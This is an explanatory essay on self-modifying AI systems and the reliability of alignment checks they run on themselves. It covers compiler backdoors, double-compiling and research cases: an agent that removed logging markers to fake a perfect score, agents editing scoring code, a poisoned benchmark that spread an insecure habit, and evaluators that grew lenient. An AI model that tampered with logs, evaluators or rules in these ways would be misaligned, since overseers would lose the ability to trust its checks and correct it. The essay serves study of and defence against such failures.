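# Whether a self-modifying AI can trust alignment checks run by its own modified self

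## The problem: a check that changes with the system it checks

A self-modifying AI system can make lasting changes to its own code, instructions, notes, tools, or neural network weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The idea is much older than any machine that could do it well. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that would design better machines, and in the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb. Large language models have made self-modification ordinary engineering, because a model that can write software can also write the software that surrounds it.

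People who deploy an AI system usually want to know that it is aligned, which here means only that it behaves as those responsible for it require, so they test a version and approve it. Once the system modifies itself, that version is gone and someone has to test again. But a system that can rewrite itself may also be able to rewrite the test, and it may do so without intending to evade it. A pass after the update can then mean either that the system is still aligned or that the test can no longer detect misalignment.

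### The parts of a system and the parts of a check

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide a modern agent into a foundation model, the large neural network at the core, and a scaffold, which is everything built around it: prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that determines what the model sees and what its outputs can bring about. A self-improvement step is an update that the system itself obtains and commits, changing either the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ or the scaffold from $\Sigma_t$ to $\Sigma_{t+1}$. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable. The two also differ in how easily they can be checked. A reviewer can compare two versions of a prompt and see which sentence is new, whereas two versions of a large network may differ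 in billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

Self-modification covers both kinds of update, as well as cases where a system builds its own replacement, for instance by training a new model. The change must be lasting, so a model modifies itself when it writes a note it will read tomorrow, but not when it merely changes its mind halfway through a conversation. The successor is the system that exists after the change, whether it is the old agent with one new line in its instructions or a network trained from scratch. A change counts even if it isn't an improvement, and one purpose of a check is to find out whether it is.

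An alignment check is any procedure for testing whether a system still meets the behavioural requirements under which people approved it. It does not test whether those requirements were good. A self-check is an alignment check that the system runs on itself, using parts it can change. An agent that can start a test program but cannot edit the program or its inputs is not running a self-check. Every check has an evaluator, the part that turns observed behaviour into a score or verdict, such as a short script that counts errors or a second language model that reads transcripts. The acceptance gate is the procedure for deciding whether to keep a proposed self-modification. It may simply keep any change that does not lower the score, in which case any fault in the evaluator becomes a fault in the gate.

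Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, place these parts in a four-stage cycle in which the system diagnoses a limitation, generates candidate revisions, evaluates them, and implements the ones it accepts. In what they call recursive self-improvement, the system also applies the four stages to the update procedure, and they warn that changing this procedure may invalidate earlier verification results. Suppose a hundred past updates all turned out well. That record is evidence about the old way of proposing and vetting updates, but it is little evidence of what a revised procedure will accept.

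### An example: the agent that may not send data out

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process supplier invoices. The agent must not send data outside the company without permission. It logs every tool call, with the destination, the data sent and any permission number. Each night a checker reads the log and reports a pass if every outbound transfer has a permission number. The agent can edit its own scaffold and start training runs on records of its past work. One day the agent updates itself, and that night the checker reports a pass. How much the company learns from the pass depends on what the update changed.

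Perhaps the modification changed only the agent's conduct. For example, the agent might have stored a note that an outside translation service handles foreign invoices well, and begun pasting invoices into it. The log would record each transfer, and the checker would find no permission numbers and report a failure. The company built the check for this case, so if modifications could change only conduct, a pass would be good evidence that the agent was still behaving properly.

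The update may instead have changed the log. An agent that repeatedly makes the same five calls has good reason to write a tool that bundles them. If the logger records one line per tool call, it will now record the bundle's name and miss the transfer inside it. The tool sends invoices outside the company, but the checker, whose code hasn't changed, finds no outbound transfers in the log and reports a pass.

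The update may instead have changed the checker. For example, to reduce false alarms, the agent might add a list of destinations for the checker to skip. If the same language model runs both the agent and the checker, training can change both at once without anyone editing the checker. Training that makes the model more likely to send data out may also make it more likely to judge such transfers acceptable when it reviews the log.

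The agent could also change the rule, which is a sentence in a file of instructions. While tidying the file, it could narrow "no data" to "no customer data", or define "permission" to include a standing approval that it issued to itself. The log would still be complete and the checker accurate, but the verdict would be correct under a rule that the company never approved.

None of these edits requires an agent that is trying to deceive anyone. A competent engineer might make any of them during routine work. An agent that wanted to get around the rule would find the same openings, and would presumably start with the log, the checker or the rule, since the checker catches a change in conduct alone. The checker can also wrongly fail an agent. A new log format can cause this even when the agent's conduct hasn't changed, and after a few nights of false failures somebody will loosen the checker.

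### Approval beforehand and reports afterwards

Whether such an agent can trust itself after an update involves two questions. Before the update, can the old system establish that its successor will keep the rule? After the update, is the successor's report that it keeps the rule evidence that it does?

In the first case, the checker is still the one the company approved, so tampering with the evaluator is not yet a concern. But the successor has not done anything yet. The old system can test it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment, but only on a limited number of cases, and the successor will later meet others. The old system can also reason about the successor's design. But if the successor is better at the work, the old system cannot in general predict its particular decisions, because a system that could would already be as good at making them. The old system has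 to rely on general facts about how the successor works. A system that requires proof of those facts runs into the Löbian obstacle, a result in mathematical logic by which an agent that reasons by proof cannot straightforwardly approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

After the update, the successor has plenty of behaviour to examine, but it does so through parts that the update may have altered. Its report is evidence only to the extent that a successor that broke the rule would have been less likely to produce the same report. The bundled tool fails this condition completely, because the checker reports a pass whether or not invoices leave the company. Repeating the check does not help, since a hundred more runs would produce a hundred more passes from the same defective log. A more capable successor would not necessarily give a more reliable report, because it may write a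 longer and better-argued one from the same log.

Answering one question does not settle the other. The company might review the bundled tool in advance, correctly conclude that it will handle invoices properly, and still lose the value of every later nightly pass because nobody asked what the tool does to the log. Or it might accept an update without review and find out the next morning what the update did, if its firewall keeps a separate record of outbound traffic. Over several updates, the two questions become linked. The system produced by Monday's update approves Tuesday's update, so any flaw missed on Monday is now in the system doing the approving.

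### Who faces the problem now

The problem is plainest in research agents that rewrite their own scaffolding. Examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results on programming tasks, and Hyperagents, in which a "meta-agent" can modify both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement procedure. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) poisoned such a system's benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The meta-agent responded with a persistent instruction telling the task agent to bypass certificate verification. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark. A plausible explanation is that the clean benchmark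 gave no reason to drop the instruction, since insecure code can pass a test of whether it works. It is hard to say how common such failures are. Pu and colleagues find that studies of reused improvement mechanisms have focused more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene.

Laboratories face a weaker version of this problem at much larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a newer figure of more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en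 septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or specify how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The new figure warrants some caution also because a claim of 90% was already circulating in 2025, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it was not true at the time.

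Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus that it increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This matters more for the value of a check than the share of code does, because it means that one family of models helps to make and test its successor, even if the true share of code is 50%.

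People still direct the work, so the system does not yet approve its own replacement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic and found that human researchers remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, the company's benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the finding about human control because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

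People can also be in control of AI agents without reading everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have turned to building tools that monitor the agents for them. These tools do part of an evaluator's job, and Claude has presumably written much of their code, since it writes most of the code at the company.

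Anthropic does not claim that the models could take over the approval. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a later filing, dated 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this judgement on the models it expects rather than on those it has observed. The filing also contains a warning that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

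### Where trust in a successor could come from

The first of three possible grounds for trusting a successor is proof. Someone, perhaps the old system, proves from a description of the successor that it will meet the requirements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine takes this approach. It is a design for a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility, meaning its average payoff by its own measure. The second ground is testing. The old system or its operators run the successor on a set of cases and keep it if the results are good enough, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with programming tasks.

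The third is a part of the check that sits outside the system, where no update can change it, like the firewall's record of outbound traffic in the invoice example. In EURISKO, the user filled this role. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Schmidhuber made in 1987, attribute much of the program's practical success to that user, who interpreted its outputs and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

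## Finding what the check depends on, and what a pass is then worth

To judge what the invoice agent's nightly pass is worth, the company first needs a list of everything that had to work to produce it. The simplest way to make the list is to work backwards from the verdict. The checker wrote the verdict by applying a rule to a log, so the list includes the checker, the rule, and the code that writes the log. It also includes the scheduler that started the checker and the file where staff read the result in the morning. If the company also tests the agent on sample invoices before accepting an update, the list should include those samples.

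For each item, the company then has to work out whether the update could have changed it, and how. The obvious route is a direct edit. A less obvious one is an inherited file, which an earlier version of the agent wrote and the successor still uses. The third is shared weights, which matter wherever a language model does part of the checking and the same model also runs the agent. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

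| The verdict rests on | Direct edit | Inherited file | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The agent rewords the instruction file | An old note defines "permission" loosely | A model that interprets the rule becomes more lenient |
| The test cases | The agent drops a sample invoice that it keeps failing | The samples come from an earlier version of the agent | A model writes new samples and omits what it tends to get wrong |
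| The logging | The agent bundles five calls into one logged call | An earlier version's tool never wrote to the log | None, if ordinary code writes the log |
| The evaluator | The agent adds a destination to skip | An earlier version's skip list is still in force | One model both makes the transfers and judges them |
| The program that runs the evaluator | The agent changes the schedule or settings | The program loads an outdated copy of the checker | None, if it is an ordinary script |
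| The record of results | The agent overwrites a failure | Last week's stored pass stands in for tonight's run | A model summarises the results for staff |

Checking file permissions isn't enough to rule out even direct edits. An agent that can't change the checker's code may still be able to write the skip list that the checker reads, so each item's inputs need listing too. The entries marked "none" are also useful. A script that looks for permission numbers is much cruder than a language model reading the log, but training the agent won't change the script.

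The company has to stop tracing a check's dependencies somewhere. The checker runs on an operating system, which runs on a processor, and the company will not inspect either. A check's trusted base is the set of components it relies on but does not test. Every check has one, and listing its components lets the company choose what to include instead of finding out after an incident.

### Thompson's compiler

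The company can miss a problem if it only reads the files after each update and crosses off every item that looks clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using a program much simpler than an AI agent. He had modified a compiler, a program that translates source code written by people into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Programmers had written the C compiler in C itself, so they needed the existing binary to build each new version.

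Thompson built the trick in stages, starting with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code, and the copy will include that too.

Next he showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source code does not. Suppose the programmers want the compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The existing binary can't translate the symbol, so the programmers first write the number 11 into the source, compile it, and install the result. The new binary can translate `\v`, so they can then replace the number in the source with `\v` and the compiler will still translate it correctly. The source no longer contains the number 11, but each binary inserts it into the next version of the compiler.

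Thompson added code to the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, that program would accept a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added more code that inserted both additions into the new binary whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both additions from the source. From then on, anyone who used the installed compiler to rebuild it from the clean source got a compiler that still contained both additions.

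For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from Thompson, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and ran it on a simulator of 1970s Unix. From the same clean source, a clean compiler produced a binary of 10,724 bytes and the doctored compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes. But a user who has only the doctored compiler has no smaller file to compare with. After one more round of compiling, the doctored compiler also reproduced itself exactly from the clean source, so it would have passed a test that compiler developers commonly use, in which a compiler rebuilds itself and they check whether the result is the same.

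Reading the source won't reveal the flaw, which is only in the binary. Reading the binary could reveal it in principle, but compilers are large, and Thompson had also doctored the tool that turns binaries back into readable instructions. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because the compiler mishandles only two particular inputs. The inserted code also did nothing when a user asked the compiler to print its intermediate output, where the added lines would have been visible.

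Accounts differ on how well the trick worked in practice. Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the compiler, and by some accounts nobody ever detected the attack. Cox, who compared several tellings, reports that a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed this and eventually broke the self-copying without working out what it was. Both accounts can be true, but a more careful attacker would not have made the mistake that gave the compiler away.

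### Wheeler's answer: build it a second way

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code. There is now an answer for compilers, though it requires more than scrutiny of the source. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proves that an idea Henry Spencer sketched in a 1998 post works under stated assumptions, and tests it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted.

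*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes the simplest case, in which a compiler is supposed to have been built from its own source. Let $A$ be the suspect binary, $s$ its published source, and $T$ a second, unrelated compiler. Let $c(s, X)$ be the binary produced by compiling $s$ with compiler $X$.

1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is $A$ again. This is a control, like the control in an experiment. Thompson's compiler would pass it, but a failure here means that something in the build process is varying and the later steps won't work.
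2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get $B = c(s, T)$. The bytes of $B$ will differ from those of $A$, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if $s$ really is the source of $A$, then $B$ should behave as $A$ does.
3. Compile $s$ again, this time with $B$, to get $c(s, B)$. Since $B$ should translate source code exactly as $A$ does, this binary should match $A$ bit for bit.

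The comparison that matters is therefore

$$c(s,\, c(s, T)) = A.$$

The suspect compiler never runs in steps 2 and 3, so any hidden code in it can't copy itself. Compiling twice makes the comparison easy, because after step 3 the tester only has to check whether two files are identical. After step 2 alone, the tester would have to decide whether two different-looking programs do the same thing, which no general method can always do.

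The method depends on $T$ being independent of $A$ in the ways that matter to the test. Wheeler calls $T$ trusted if there is justified confidence that neither it nor the machine it runs on contains hidden code that would affect this test. A trusted $T$ can be slow, or even malicious in other respects. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant the same flaw in both compilers, often without knowing which compiler the defender will choose as $T$. The defender can make this harder by choosing a $T$ that is older than $A$, comes from different developers, and runs on different hardware. Ideally, no version of $A$ has ever compiled $T$, even during $T$'s initial development. An old version of $A$ is a poor choice, because both versions may descend from the same corrupted ancestor.

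Using $T$ as a separate check is safer than replacing the suspect compiler with it, because an attacker must corrupt both compilers rather than $T$ alone. As a check, $T$ also needs to compile only one program, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. Verified proof checkers use the same idea.

A well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson seems to count against all this. They had developers independently write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some parts of a specification are hard for everyone. Wheeler replies that diverse double-compiling looks for a flaw that copies itself and affects selected programs, and that two teams are very unlikely to write the same flaw of this kind by accident. He grants that the test can miss an ordinary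 mistake that both compilers share. His reply works well for compilers but much less well for language models that check each other, because there the worry is largely about ordinary shared mistakes, and two models trained on similar data have more in common than two programmers with the same specification.

Even a perfect match establishes only that this binary corresponds to this source. The source may be malicious, so someone still has to read it, and reading only the latest version is not enough. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which somebody puts malicious code into version 2 of the source and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the malicious code can survive in version 3's binary even though the source of versions 1 and 3 is clean. He recommends repeating the test on every release. An agent that updates itself daily has the same weakness if a reviewer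 looks at its files only once a month.

A mismatch does not show what went wrong. When Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, the files did not match at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process did not fully rebuild the compiler, although its documentation said it did. One library's compiled file was newer than its source, so the build tool copied the old file into the next stage, and the finished compiler contained output from two compilers. There had been no attack, and the files matched once he forced the library to rebuild. A company that filled in the inherited-file column from the documentation would have missed this file.

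How much of this applies to a self-modifying AI system depends on which part changed. The company can rebuild the invoice checker from reviewed files, using tools the agent has never touched, and compare the result with what is running. The company has no similar procedure for a neural network's weights. Repeating a large training run on different hardware or software will usually give different numbers even if nothing is wrong, and the training data does not specify how the network should behave. If the model has changed, the company will therefore usually have to treat a pass as evidence of uncertain strength.

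### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out that strength. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from measurements. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has left the system misaligned. An aligned system passes the check 95% of the time. A misaligned system passes an intact check 5% of the time and a broken one every time. Let $b$ be the share of misaligned systems that face a broken check. The chance that a misaligned system passes is then

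$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned}) = 0.05(1-b) + b.$$

Before the check, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of alignment. After a pass, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of 0.95, the probability that an aligned AI passes, to the probability that a misaligned one passes. If misalignment never comes with a broken check, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds rise to 171 to 1 and the remaining risk of misalignment is 1 in 172, or about 0.6%.

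| Share of misaligned systems with a broken check ($b$) | Chance that a misaligned system passes | Ratio in favour of alignment | Risk of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 10.5% |

In the last row, a pass is worthless, and the risk ends up slightly above the initial 10% because aligned systems occasionally fail the check while misaligned ones never do. But a pass loses much of its value even at small $b$. At $b = 10\%$, the risk is already nearly triple its value at $b = 0$. Once $b$ is above about 5%, a misaligned system that passes is more likely to have faced a broken check than to have passed a working one.

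The check's overall accuracy would not reveal any of this. In the last row, the check still gives the right verdict on 85.5% of updates because most updates are harmless and it passes most of those.

The number of broken checks is also a poor guide to the risk that a system that passes is misaligned. Suppose that 10% of all updates break the check, and that a broken check passes every system. If the breakages are unrelated to alignment, the risk after a pass is about 1.7%. If they all fall on misaligned systems, it is 10.5%, and if they all fall on aligned ones, it is 0.6%. The check breaks equally often in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes from how often a change that makes the system misaligned also breaks the check.

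This is what the company should look for in its list. The bundled tool is about as bad as a change can be, because the same code sends out the invoices and keeps the transfers out of the log. Training a model that also serves as the evaluator is worrying for a similar reason. The poisoned benchmark in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) both taught coding agents an insecure habit and gave them a better score for it. If an agent is trying to get around the rule and can reach the check, $b$ will be close to 1, since the agent has little reason to misbehave while the check still works.

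A break in the check that is unrelated to the agent's conduct is less serious at first, but it may persist. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of breaking the check by accident, and nobody repairs it. After 30 updates, there is about a 45% chance that the check is broken when an update next makes the agent misaligned. The company would then be close to the 50% row of the table, even though no single update had both broken the check and made the agent misaligned.

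Making the check more accurate would do very little to lower the risk here. With $b$ at 50%, an intact check that never missed a misaligned system would lower the risk after a pass only from 5.8% to 5.5%. Adding a second check helps only if it does not break along with the first. If the second check has the same error rates and the update breaks both together, two passes still leave a risk of 5.8%. If the second check always stays intact, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, two passes leave 0.3%. A second language model reading the same defective log would break along with the first check, while the firewall's own record of outbound traffic would be much closer to an independent check that stays intact.

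## How self-tests have been weakened in practice

The invoice agent is a made-up example, but checks in research systems have failed in similar ways. Agents have removed the evidence that a detector relied on, edited code that scores or records their work, and learned bad habits from faulty test material. In other systems, the check never became good because the improvement loop rewarded only task scores. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, locking the evaluator's code doesn't fix a faulty test.

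### Removed evidence: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest case is one that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report about their own system. It starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model with fixed weights and some Python code around it. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a loop:

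1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but any agent in the archive can become a parent.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and gets a score.
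4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. The rule for accepting new agents was unusually loose, since a low score didn't exclude an agent and only made it less likely to be chosen as a parent. The agents could rewrite their own tools and ways of working, but not the code that chose parents and maintained the archive of agents.

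Zhang and colleagues also tried the loop on a reliability problem. When the input became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. To score agents on this, the researchers added markers to the log wherever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

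Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use and, if the log was clean, up to 1 more for using tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool use on one task is likely to do it on others.

After 150 rounds, agent 96 had legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make invented tool use easier to detect, then tried various ways to stop it, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. The last modification in its lineage had removed the markers that the detector searched for in the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found none and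 gave full marks.

In the code, this modification looks like routine cleanup. It replaces the text markers with a tidier record of each tool call, and a comment describes the change as a move to a structured format. A reviewer who didn't know what else read the log might well approve it. The invoice agent's bundled tool defeated its checker in the same way.

The score did not reveal the hack. If 1.67 means full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third, the honest agent scored only one point lower than the hacked one, on one task. A loop that favours high scorers as parents would, other things being equal, have favoured the hacked agent. A better sign was that agent 114 reached the maximum after only two modifications in its lineage. The archive also kept every change, so the researchers could see exactly which lines had been removed. A rule against changing the logging would not have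 distinguished the two agents, because the honest agent's lineage had also changed the logging, and had improved it.

Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for invented tool use while the agents modified themselves. They found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see these functions. But even with the functions hidden, agent 114 removed the markers they depended on. The instruction to leave the markers alone may even have been a clue that something depended on them.

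### Edited evaluators and records

An agent that can edit the scoring code can falsify its score directly. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a mostly useful update in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. To find out how often anything like this happens, they had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, audit the published runs of several self-improving systems for changes that corrupted how a system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its versions.

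It found at least one such change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. The rates were 84.6% for ADAS and 18.3% for AFlow, two other systems that search for better agent designs and workflows. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned record-keeping, which is where agent 114 made its change. Many of the changes lasted into the final best agents, which carried an average of 5.2 in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of these had entered within the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100.

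These figures are weak evidence that agents often rig their scores. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on faults they had planted in real updates. It found 74.9% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits planted for comparison. At that rate, an update with ten harmless edits would have about a 48% chance of being flagged, assuming false alarms are independent. The planted harmless edits were designed to look like faults, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary edits is presumably lower, but false alarms could still account for part of the total.

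The definition is also broad. It ignores intent and whether the change raised the agent's score, so a record that names the wrong version of an agent counts. A change to "evaluation" may also leave the test that decides an agent's future unaffected, because many agents have their own step for choosing among several attempts, and the change may be to that step. This breadth may be why the audit found so much in the Darwin Gödel Machine when Zhang and colleagues had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents. The audit does support the conclusion that self-improving agents frequently edit code on which scores and records depend, and that some faulty edits stay there for a long time.

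An evaluator can also become lenient without anyone editing its code. Pu and colleagues cite one experiment in which a model's code reviews grew more favourable while the code got worse, and another in which graders grew more permissive without any gain in ability.

### Contaminated test material

The evaluator can work as designed and still push an agent in the wrong direction if the test material is bad, as with the poisoned benchmark that taught agents to skip certificate checks. Code that skips them lets an attacker pose as the website. Roesner and Kohno tried the benchmark on three systems:

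- The Darwin Gödel Machine, which here wrote itself new tools.
- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which changes the instructions for its own coding agent after a committee of three language-model judges has reviewed each change.
- Hyperagents, which also changes its instructions, but has no such committee.

To test whether the evolved agents also skipped the certificate check outside the benchmark, Roesner and Kohno gave them ten new tasks that gave no reason to skip it, such as fetching a page from an ordinary public website. Each agent solved every task three times, producing 30 solutions. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions. After evolving on the flawed version, Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions in both runs. SICA did the same in all three of its runs, two on the open model Qwen3.5-397B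 and one on Sonnet 4.5.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate. Its standard prompt asks for improvements to general coding ability and discourages fixes for particular tasks, so Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite it before the agents produced any tools that could carry the fault. Even then, the result depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, all 30 solutions were insecure in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, another open model, one run produced an insecure tool, but the agent never used it, and all its solutions were safe. Sonnet 4.5 tried to handle the certificate errors safely, and its solutions were safe too.

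The ten tasks all involved fetching a web address and were fairly simple, so the agents might have been reacting to how closely they resembled the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno added five tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up the coordinates of a city. The contaminated agents still wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 solutions, and in all 15 in some runs.

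They then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue to evolve on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of its 30 solutions to the original ten tasks were insecure afterwards.

| System and model | After a clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark aimed at this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 27 | 8 |
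| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

All three agents scored 100% on the clean benchmark, which tested only whether the code worked, but nearly all the code they wrote for the new tasks was insecure.

The failure of the general security benchmark is more surprising, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task to it that tested for this fault. However, the task did not mention secure web connections, which was the cue the agents had learned to respond to by skipping the certificate check. Without the cue, they often wrote safe code and passed. The benchmark therefore did little to remove the habit, which returned on tasks that mentioned secure connections.

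Only the benchmark that targeted the fault made much difference, and its designers had to know about the fault already. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the insecure one.

SICA's review committee had a chance to catch the problem. In the Qwen runs, all three judges endorsed skipping the check as a way to raise the benchmark score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the part of the system that proposes changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested weakening it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction survived.

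Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto insecure changes. It approved the first such change, partly because the agent would otherwise fail the test, but rejected the next one. The judges still worked, but they had accepted the benchmark score as a reason to relax the rule they were supposed to protect.

### Neglected checks

A check can also be weak because the improvement process never rewarded a good one. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a language model at each step. The tasks were playing two arcade games and a survival game, managing the capacity of a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from several apps. The agents revised their programs over repeated rounds, and the process kept a new version only if it performed the task better.

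Some instructions also asked for runtime checks, which are code that tests whether the program's assumptions still hold. Having better checks did not improve a version's chance of being selected. The researchers then froze the programs, changed the environment, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original performance.

The programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reached high scores, but their checks missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in the arcade game Kangaroo, 64% in the online service and 89% in the daily report. Only in the survival game did the checks catch all the failures, of which there were eight. In the arcade games and the online service, where a program can detect whether it is succeeding, a simple rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual level missed only 7% to 9% of the same failures.

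In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine has to rescue divers. One program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check had nothing to test and reported no error while rescues fell to zero.

Codex could have caught and repaired many of the failures it missed. When Cao and colleagues called it back to programs that had failed without raising an alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 failures in Seaquest and all of them in the online service and the daily report, without being told what had changed. The researchers then added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. For new programs, Codex's share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the daily report. Three open models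 given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the daily report.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because most tasks had few programs and a few changes caused many of the failures. When Cao and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for Kangaroo reached down to 8%, and only the daily report's range stayed entirely above 50%. They did not test the obvious remedy, a loop that selects programs for the quality of their checks.

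The environment changed in these experiments, but the same weakness matters when an agent modifies itself, because the modification can put it in situations that its old checks never covered.

The loop can also leave out a requirement altogether. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs and writing notes that summarised the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given these notes. Reminding the agent that the notes were only for reference raised the figure to just 66.9%.

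In another experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming tasks, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generates three answers and selects one, and the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers. This is often sensible for ordinary programming tasks, but a more detailed answer to a harmful request may do more damage. A reviewer who read the workflow would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

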